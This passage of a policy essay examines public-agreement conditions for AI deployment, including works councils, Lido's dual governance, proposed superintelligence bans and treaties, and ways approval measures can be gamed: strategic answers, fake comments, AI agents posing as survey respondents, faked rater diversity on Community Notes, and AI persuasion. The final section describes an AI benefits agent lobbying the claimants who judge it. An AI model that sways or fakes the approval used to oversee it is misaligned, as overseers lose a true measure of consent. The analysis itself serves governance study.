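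Works agreements on AI typically take months to negotiate, and companies often replace their tools. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, therefore recommends agreements that cover categories of AI use instead of named systems. The toolkit itself, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), adds that each system should have its own addendum. Otherwise, the works council could find that it had consented to a much more capable system than it had in mind. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide by the German digital industry association Bitkom, similarly suggests that an agreement should cover changes to AI systems as well as their introduction.

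The CHRO Association says works councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. This is encouraging, but companies that involve their councils early may already have had better relations with staff.

The council cannot easily withdraw its consent. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but its terms on matters that a conciliation board can decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. A council that regrets agreeing to an AI system therefore has to negotiate new terms, whereas the city's residents could stop the benefits agent with one bad survey result.

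### Lido's delay for people who object

Lido pools people's deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and uses them to help run the network in return for rewards. Depositors receive a token, stETH, that represents their share. But the holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works, and they could approve a software change that puts the deposits at risk.

Lido's depositors can't vote on changes, so Lido lets them delay a change until they can leave. Lido calls this dual governance. After LDO holders approve a change, there is normally a three-day wait before anyone can carry it out. During that time, depositors can object by locking their stETH in an escrow contract, a program that holds the tokens.

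According to Lido's guide, once objectors lock 1% of all stETH, Lido can't carry out any approved changes for 5 to 45 days, depending on how much is locked. If the delay grows linearly up to the second threshold of 10%, locking 5.5% would mean a delay of 25 days. *LIP-28*, the Lido proposal that set these thresholds, lets LDO holders keep approving changes during the delay, but not carry them out.

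If the locked share reaches 10%, a "rage quit" begins, and Lido can't carry out any changes until the objectors have withdrawn their money. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* illustrates this with a hypothetical takeover in which a large LDO holder proposes a change that endangers deposits. Objectors lock their tokens, and if the LDO holders refuse to cancel the change, the objectors leave before it can affect them.

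This almost reverses the city's rule, which lets the benefits agent run even if 40% of residents object. Lido's changes need no support from depositors, but 1% of them can delay a change. The low threshold is reasonable because a delay does much less harm than a theft, and because most depositors won't follow every vote. *Dual Governance*, an analysis on Lido's research forum, lists sparing users from too many decisions as one of the design's aims.

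Objectors also take a risk, which makes an objection more credible than a "no" in a survey. Anyone whose tokens are locked when a rage quit begins must leave Lido. Objectors who had already requested a withdrawal can lock the receipt for it instead, but Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that they would then wait another 60 to 180 days after a rage quit.

The measure counts money instead of people, so one depositor with 10% of all stETH could halt everything, while thousands of small depositors with 0.9% between them couldn't start a delay. The stakes are at least easy to audit, as Farzulla's stake-weighted rule requires. A city couldn't copy this for housing benefit, because claimants have no deposits to lock up and can't get the benefit elsewhere.

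### What a general-purpose AI model lacks

People in all four systems answer a narrow question. A rater judges one note, a Wikipedia editor one task, a works council one workplace system and a Lido depositor one set of changes. A general-purpose AI model can write code, discuss an illness and help decide who gets a loan, so a single answer about the whole model would mean very little.

Each system also has a **known population**, meaning that someone can identify who may take part. X has a record of its raters, an employer has a list of its staff, and the blockchain records every stETH token. But these lists are manageable partly because they leave people out. X doesn't give a special say to the author of a post, and a works council doesn't represent the customers whom a workplace AI system may affect. The public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing, and there is no obvious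 list to start from.

The third shared feature is a **tolerable default**. A post without a note is no worse than before, Wikipedia can manage without a new bot, and an employer can keep its old software for a few more months. A general-purpose model has such a default before its release, since people can keep using what they already have. That default may disappear once hospitals and businesses depend on the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies if people later withdraw their agreement.

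People can apply an agreement condition to one use of a general-purpose model. SpaceXAI's note writer runs partly on Grok 4.20, and raters judge its notes without having to decide whether Grok is acceptable in general. Judging every output wouldn't work for most other uses, though. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. At ten ratings per answer, a model that answered a billion questions a day would need ten billion ratings a day, and its users would have to let strangers read their conversations. It would be more practical to approve a defined task in advance, as Wikipedia's editors do with bots, and then check a sample of the work.

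## Pause clauses in campaigns, bills and treaties

A pause clause would stop a whole class of AI systems until certain conditions hold. Most proposals to halt AI take this form, whereas a Wikipedia editor who successfully opposes a bot stops only that bot. A pause clause is also an agreement condition only if lifting the pause requires a measured degree of public agreement, and hardly any include that requirement.

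The best-known pause clause is in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Two bills followed in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the American bill, which they sponsor. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a British bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, has its own demands. Some AI companies have also promised to stop under conditions they set themselves.

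| Proposal | What stops | What would lift the halt | Who judges | Role of public agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | Required, but with no measure or threshold |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Governments and a new international agency | Indirect |
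| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence | Nothing, since the ban is permanent | Congress could repeal it | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Development of advanced AI | A new federal regulator with rules and reviews in place | The regulator | None |
| Sobel's bill | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Presumably a change in the law | Parliament | None |
| Treaty design | Large training runs and some AI research | Proven safety methods and strong controls on misuse | A council, at first only the US and China | None |
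| Company frameworks | The company's own development or release of a model | Safeguards that the company considers adequate | The company | None |

### "Strong public buy-in"

The city had to settle seven things before it could apply its rule to the benefits agent. The Statement specifies only one of them, the fallback state, which is that superintelligence stays prohibited. It leaves the other six open, including whose buy-in counts and how many people must agree.

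The Statement's organisers treat polls as evidence of buy-in. According to Hardin, who announced the Statement for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the institute's own poll showed that superintelligence lacks buy-in. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder, complained that no developer had asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The poll covered only Americans. If a poll can show that buy-in is missing, a later poll could presumably show that buy-in exists. But the Statement gives no way to tell whether agreement from 55% of Americans would be enough, or whether people in India and Nigeria would have to agree too.

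Even supporters of the Statement read it differently. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes the first condition but leaves out the second. The difference would matter if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe while most people still objected, perhaps because they expected to lose their jobs. The Statement's wording would then keep the prohibition in force even though adequate safety measures existed.

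The vagueness probably helped the campaign. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They might not have agreed on a percentage or a list of countries. A law would have to specify such details, because companies need to know when the prohibition ends.

PauseAI's early proposal called for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments. But democratic control is different from public agreement, because an elected government could control a system that most of its citizens don't want.

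In March 2026, PauseAI and FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration's stated aim is to keep humans in charge of AI, which again concerns control more than the permission of the people affected.

### What happened to "broad societal consensus"

Scientists have proposed a condition like the Statement's before, for heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child could pass on. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organising committee concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there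 was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The second condition applied to each use separately. A consensus on preventing a fatal disease, for example, would not have covered making children taller. But the committee did not define "broad", specify which society it meant, or name anyone to declare that a consensus existed. Later documents set weaker conditions.

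| Year | Document | What it asked for from the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Statement of the first summit, Washington | Broad societal consensus |
| 2017 | *Human Genome Editing*, by the US National Academies | Continuing public participation and input |
| 2018 | Statement of the second summit, Hong Kong | Attention to effects on society |
| 2020 | *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, by an international commission | Extensive societal dialogue before a country decides |
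| 2023 | Statement of the third summit, London | Continued public discussion, with no stated level of agreement |

The 2015 wording made consensus a condition, although it didn't say how to measure it. The 2020 wording replaced consensus with dialogue, which is a form of consultation. A government can satisfy a requirement for dialogue by holding one, even if most people who take part object.

Critics of the 2015 phrase argued that nobody could tell when the world had reached a broad consensus, or what would count as evidence of one. A worldwide consensus may be unattainable because countries differ so much in religion and law. A national consensus is more realistic, but patients could then travel to whichever country permitted the procedure first.

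In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and 16 others tried to make the phrase workable in a *Nature* article calling for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, evaluated the case openly and found broad societal consensus among its own people. Consensus did not mean unanimity or a simple majority, and national authorities would judge whether it existed. The proposal specified whose consensus was needed and who would judge it, but still had no measure or threshold.

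The consensus condition did not stop He Jiankui, the one scientist known to have ignored it. Just before the 2018 summit, news broke that he had edited embryos in China and that twin girls had been born from them. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Laws have probably done more than the consensus condition to prevent further cases. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited heritable genome editing, and that none explicitly permitted it.

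Experts may have weakened the wording to drop a test that nobody could apply, or to remove an obstacle once the technology looked more usable. Either could happen with superintelligence. If companies are ready to build it before there is a way to measure "strong public buy-in", whoever interprets the phrase will be under great pressure to accept a public consultation instead.

### Two bills without a public test

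The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke either provision would face a "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

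Checking whether an agency has published rules is much easier than checking whether society has reached a consensus. But a pause tied to those rules would depend on whoever controls the agency. A president who wanted faster development could appoint a head who issued weak rules within weeks, and a Congress that wanted a longer pause could withhold the agency's funding. The pause would end when the rules took effect even if 80% of Americans objected, and they could respond only through elections and ordinary politics.

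Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech proposing a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

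The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced this way seldom become law without the government's help. They compete for a few hours of debate on certain Fridays, and a single MP's objection can stop one that the House hasn't had time to discuss. The government had already refused to support the bill.

### A treaty that leaves the public out

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present their treaty as a practical version of the Statement's prohibition. It would forbid new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty would forbid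 training a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing models.

The members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods would soon let developers reach the capabilities it is meant to prevent while staying within a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> now.

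The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting it open, but suggest four:

- Researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- There is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
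- A single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

World leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Public buy-in isn't on the list, although Scher and colleagues quote the Statement's demand for it in their introduction.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the council can respond quickly. But they argue for the treaty on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, the decision to resume development would also affect everyone, but the council's first two members would represent only about a fifth of the world's people.

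A treaty could require a public vote before the council lifts the halt. Each government would then have to trust the other country's vote count, which may be harder than checking each other's chips.

### Companies' promises to stop

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company would halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

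Anthropic used to promise to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy required. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

In both cases, the company measures the danger and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may soon see more of the evidence. As Landemore and Tang recount in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for slower improvement of AI models. He promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to what employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

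On 29 September, AI executives signed a further commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that it was only "morally binding" and left audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open when anyone should use it, which is more cautious than the call for an international slowdown that Landemore and Tang describe.

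### An assembly as a witness

Landemore and Tang doubt that the promised evaluators can reassure a company's rivals, let alone a rival government, because the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so hunters leave only if they fear someone else will. The stag represents an AI frontier that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

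The table gives invented values to one developer's outcomes.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's view, that the rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better when

4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

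The developer will slow down without being forced if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Being that sure is harder with more rivals, if one defector is enough to spoil the result. A developer with five rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, can be only 59% sure that all of them will, so it would race. To slow down, it would need to be about 92% sure of each one.

Landemore and Tang describe two such games, one inside the other. Companies race each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. The companies' main argument against binding rules is that China would win, so a credible agreement between the governments would also remove the companies' best excuse.

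Assuring each party that the others are keeping to a pause requires verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators can check what a company is doing, and the assembly would serve as the witness. Its members would own no shares in an AI company and answer to no government, so a rival would have less reason to suspect them of hiding a violation.

The assembly wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, since its purpose is to reassure the parties. Landemore and Tang reject the idea that only a global authority with coercive powers could solve the problem. But to work as a witness, the assembly would need at least the right to see the evaluators' evidence and to publish its findings without permission from a company or government. If it could also order a halt, it would be closer to a regulator, and governments might be less willing to let it in.

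An assembly without binding powers would be at L1 on the Democracy Levels, because companies and governments could ignore its verdict. They could still face penalties for doing so. In her separate August plan for a global AI constitution, Landemore suggests that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. The same penalties could support an assembly on pace, but only if the governments that control those benefits agreed to withhold them.

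The parties might not believe the assembly. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust an assembly that relied on them. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment for criticising their government. An assembly seems better at showing that the judges are impartial than at showing that the technical evidence is correct.

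The argument also depends on how much each side values winning. Suppose a government assigns a value of 5, instead of 3, to gaining a lead over a rival that slows down. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the rival is likely to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve by reassurance alone. Donald Trump seems to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Evidence that the winner would also be in danger could turn the game back into a stag hunt, so the assembly might help more by publicising the risks than by vouching for anyone's behaviour.

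Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global assembly, although its first subject was to be climate change.

### Objections to pausing

A common objection to a pause is that its supporters don't explain what it is for. A delay makes nobody safer unless people use the time well, and without a stated purpose nobody can tell when the pause has succeeded. The objection is weaker against the treaty, which specifies the research to be done during the halt, and against the American pause, which gives a regulator time to write rules. It is much stronger against a pause that ends with public buy-in, because people might come to accept superintelligence because it had become safer, because they had got used to the idea, or because companies had advertised it well. Such a pause clause should specify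 what people will learn before anyone asks them again whether they accept it.

A pause could also delay the safety research needed to end it, if researchers need advanced AI to do that research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to rely on. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

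Some definitions would halt more than their supporters may intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the American bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account it would outlaw systems that people use now.

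The bill's definition of superintelligence is broad too. It includes a system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, whereas the Statement's definition requires AI to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Sanders and Casar could answer that some existing systems are dangerous enough to ban, but then "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what the bill prohibits. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This would avoid much of the problem, but it would need to define the term carefully, since the present bill uses it once without a definition. The treaty instead limits new training by the amount of computing power and leaves existing models in use. That limit is easier to check, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

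The British government has said that Sobel's bill is "not the right approach". A British ban would do little by itself, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. It would still matter somewhat, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The lawmakers' letter partly addresses this concern by asking for an international agreement as well as a national law.

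Rivals abroad are the hardest problem for any national pause. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A new federal department could easily take longer than that to hire staff and write its rules. Even if the United States and China both paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries could stop them.

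The American bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but it doesn't make the pause depend on other countries joining. The treaty's members would first respond to a country developing superintelligence with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. These measures make the halt more credible, but they could also lead to serious conflict with a country that never agreed to it.

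Enforcement would give governments more power at home as well, because they would monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power. They argue that the present course is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of it. That is a reason to limit the companies' power, but it doesn't show that the public should trust a council of governments instead. Narrow legal powers, published inspection results and a requirement that each country's people periodically renew the council's authority would help.

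## How the measurement can be manipulated

If permission to run an AI system depends on a number, anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to manipulate that number. The simplest way is to answer falsely, and social choice theory shows when that works.

### When a false answer pays

In the first section's example, 40 of the 100 residents most want the agent to decide every claim, 35 most want caseworkers to decide, and 25 most want the shared arrangement. If the arrangement with the most first places wins, the agent decides every claim. The 25 residents who favor the shared arrangement like that result least, so they can get one they prefer by falsely ranking caseworkers first, which gives caseworkers 60 first places.

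Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't fully remove this problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz later proved a similar theorem for rules that can name several winners. Neither theorem shows how often such opportunities arise. In a city of 200,000 adults, one person's answer almost never matters, so the danger comes mainly from groups that coordinate, like the 25.

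The theorem doesn't apply to the city's yes-or-no question because it has only two outcomes. With a fixed threshold, residents can never make the outcome they want more likely by answering against it. But a resident who finds the agent acceptable and still prefers caseworkers does best by answering "no". If many people do this, the approval share measures preference instead of acceptance, and the auditor can't tell from the answers whether this has happened.

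### Exaggerated objections

People gain more from exaggerating under rules that give minorities a veto, because a few objections can outweigh many approvals. One such rule, the approval-weighted veto core of Dong and colleagues, assumes truthful answers. Suppose ten residents consider five versions of the agent, and all ten find version A acceptable, though two rank it third. Nobody can block A if everyone answers honestly.

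The two then say that A is unacceptable and rank it last. Two people now object to A and eight accept it, and the objectors claim to prefer four of the five versions to it. The rule blocks A because 2/8 (0.25) is greater than 1 − 4/5 (0.20), so their favourite version has one fewer rival when the council makes its choice. They have to lie about both A's acceptability and its rank. If they had called A unacceptable but still ranked it third, the threshold would have been 1 − 2/5 (0.60), and the rule would not have blocked A. Under the city's 60% rule, the same lie would only have reduced A's approval share from 100% to 80%.

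Other residents can do this too. If the ten form five pairs, and each pair exaggerates its objection to a different version, the rule blocks all five versions, even though everyone would accept any of them. The caseworkers then keep deciding every claim, which may be the outcome none of the ten wanted.

### Who gains, and how many fake answers it takes

If the survey has a single yes-or-no question, a manipulator has more to gain from changing who answers, the survey's wording and timing, or what people believe beforehand. The developer and the department that bought the agent want the condition to be met. A competing developer wants it to fail, and caseworkers who expect to lose their jobs might too. For a more important system, a hostile state could use a rival's agreement condition to keep that rival from using its own technology.

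The threshold affects how hard it is for each side to manipulate the result. Suppose a manipulator can add fake answers to a survey of 1,000 people, and true support is two percentage points on the wrong side of the threshold for them.

| Threshold | Fake "yes" answers needed to pass | Fake "no" answers needed to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 41 |
| 60% | 50 | 34 |
| 75% | 80 | 27 |
| 90% | 200 | 23 |

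A high threshold makes it harder to fake agreement but easier to fake a lack of it. Setting a lower threshold for stopping the agent than for starting it makes this second kind of manipulation harder, as well as protecting against chance results. If true support is 62% and the agent stops only below 55%, a saboteur needs 128 fake answers to stop it instead of 34.

### Invented people

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped US internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel 2021). An industry group had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021), or about 50 cents each. The contractors were supposed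 to attract real comments with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up answers in the names of real consumers. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* includes the case of a comment submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The Daily Beast reports that a 19-year-old student apparently used automated software to submit about 7.7 million other fake comments.

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew what their contractors were doing. An AI developer could similarly pay for honest outreach and receive invented supporters, especially if contractors earn more for delivering more names.

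The fake comments had no formal power over the decision. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law focuses on the arguments in comments and doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. An agreement condition that counted comments would remove that protection against fake ones.

Large numbers of comments can influence officials anyway. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency was considering fees on gas heaters, and more than 20,000 emails opposing them came from a platform that advertises its use of AI. The board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The magazine Planning reports that the agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent an email. Five replies are too few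 to estimate how many emails were fake. The emails also may not have decided the vote, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge such rules in court.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Many commercial polls use panels that anyone can join. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers such polls. The agent poses as different respondents, each with an age, an income, a home state and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots.

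Westwood then told the agent to favour one political party. The fake respondents kept reporting the same party membership, but the share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, adding between 10 and 52 fake ones would have changed which candidate was ahead. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives the cost of each fake respondent as five cents.

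*Reply to Westwood* (2026), by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, argues that Westwood showed only that an AI agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. To manipulate a well-run panel, the agent would also have to join, build up a believable history and avoid checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. The group includes one employee and one former adviser of the panel company Prolific.

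Evidence from real panels suggests that the choice of panel matters a great deal. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that AI agents often fail and people rarely do. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text. A study that Prolific paid for flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

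Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew the tests to build an agent that could pass them. Four of the tests never caught it, and the expert did not try to evade the fifth. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. That should deter ordinary fraud, but it would deter a developer much less, because the developer would be paying for permission to deploy. Running 50 such agents, enough to raise the city's result from 58% to 60%, would cost about $310. Getting 50 accounts into a panel would probably be harder than paying for the agents.

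Fake respondents could bias a survey about AI even if nobody has told them how to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' data, using AI to complete surveys was rated more ethical in responses that failed the tests (2.47 on average) than in the others (1.04). People who use AI to answer surveys presumably approve of doing so, so the gap might be smaller for a question on another subject, such as housing benefit.

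### Faking agreement between opponents

Flooding a survey with supporters works less well if the rule requires agreement across groups, as Community Notes does on X, because a manipulator also has to fake diversity. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied how someone could do this. X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so one person could control some accounts that appear left-leaning and others that appear right-leaning. If these accounts all approve the same note, the scoring model counts this as agreement between opponents.

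Using past data from X, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the 0.40 threshold. They put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for maintaining the accounts.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The model in effect fits a straight line to the ratings along the viewpoint scale and uses the line's height at the midpoint as the note's score. If the existing ratings are all high and come from the left, adding a low rating from further left tilts the line and raises it at the midpoint.

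These estimates cover only the core of X's system. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and ordinary users may rate a bad note back down once it appears. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X introduced a defence before they published.

Manipulators can also suppress helpful notes. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could completely suppress those with a particular slant while leaving most others unaffected. The whole system failed only when bad raters made up 5–20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were, which is far more accounts than it takes to promote one note.

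The city's measurement would have a similar weakness if it multiplied claimants' approval share by other residents' and let people report their own group. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 30 of the 100 claimants and 585 of the 900 others accept the agent. Adding 20 fake claimants who accept it raises the overall approval share only from 61.5% to 62.3%. But it raises the claimants' share from 30% to 42%, and the product from 0.195 to 0.271, an increase of almost 40%. The city would prevent this by taking group membership from its benefit records.

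### Changing what people believe

A manipulator who can't fake respondents can try to persuade real ones. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

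The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to argue mainly with facts, which earlier work, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had found effective. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

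If 58% of the city's adults accept the agent, a developer needs another 4,000 people to reach 60%. At a conversion rate of 48%, that would take about 8,300 conversations, or one for every ten objectors. The real number would probably be higher, because some of the 48% might have changed their answers without any persuasion. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, which most residents wouldn't do with a stranger's chatbot.

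Persuasion isn't always manipulation. Residents' agreement to the agent is worth more than before if a campaign won it with accurate information, but less if they agreed because of false claims or because only one side could afford a campaign. The city could require campaigners to publish what their chatbots say and give opponents equal space in the material it sends out, but it would still need people to check thousands of claims.

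### Choosing the moment

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those they could reach, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer that knows the survey date would therefore campaign just before it. Most of the effect might be gone by the next survey, but the agent would have kept its permission in the meantime. Opponents could use the same tactic to get the agent stopped.

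The department could also use timing to influence the result, by delaying the survey after a scandal or settling doubtful claims generously in the month before it. If it controls the wording as well, it can change the result more than most campaigns could. The city's rule should therefore fix both the wording and the schedule before the agent starts work.

### When the system influences its own judges

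An outside campaigner has to find the agent's opponents and get their attention, but the benefits agent already writes to all 20,000 claimants, 14,000 of whom object to it. If it discussed the survey with every objector and persuaded a quarter of them (about half the rate in the experiments), acceptance among claimants would rise from 30% to 47.5%. The city's approval share would rise from 61.5% to about 63%. Some claimants might also say "yes" because they feared the agent would otherwise treat their claim less favourably.

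The developer could manipulate the measurement without planning to. If the developer keeps adjusting the agent to improve claimants' satisfaction ratings, the agent may become good at winning approval, whether or not it decides claims well.

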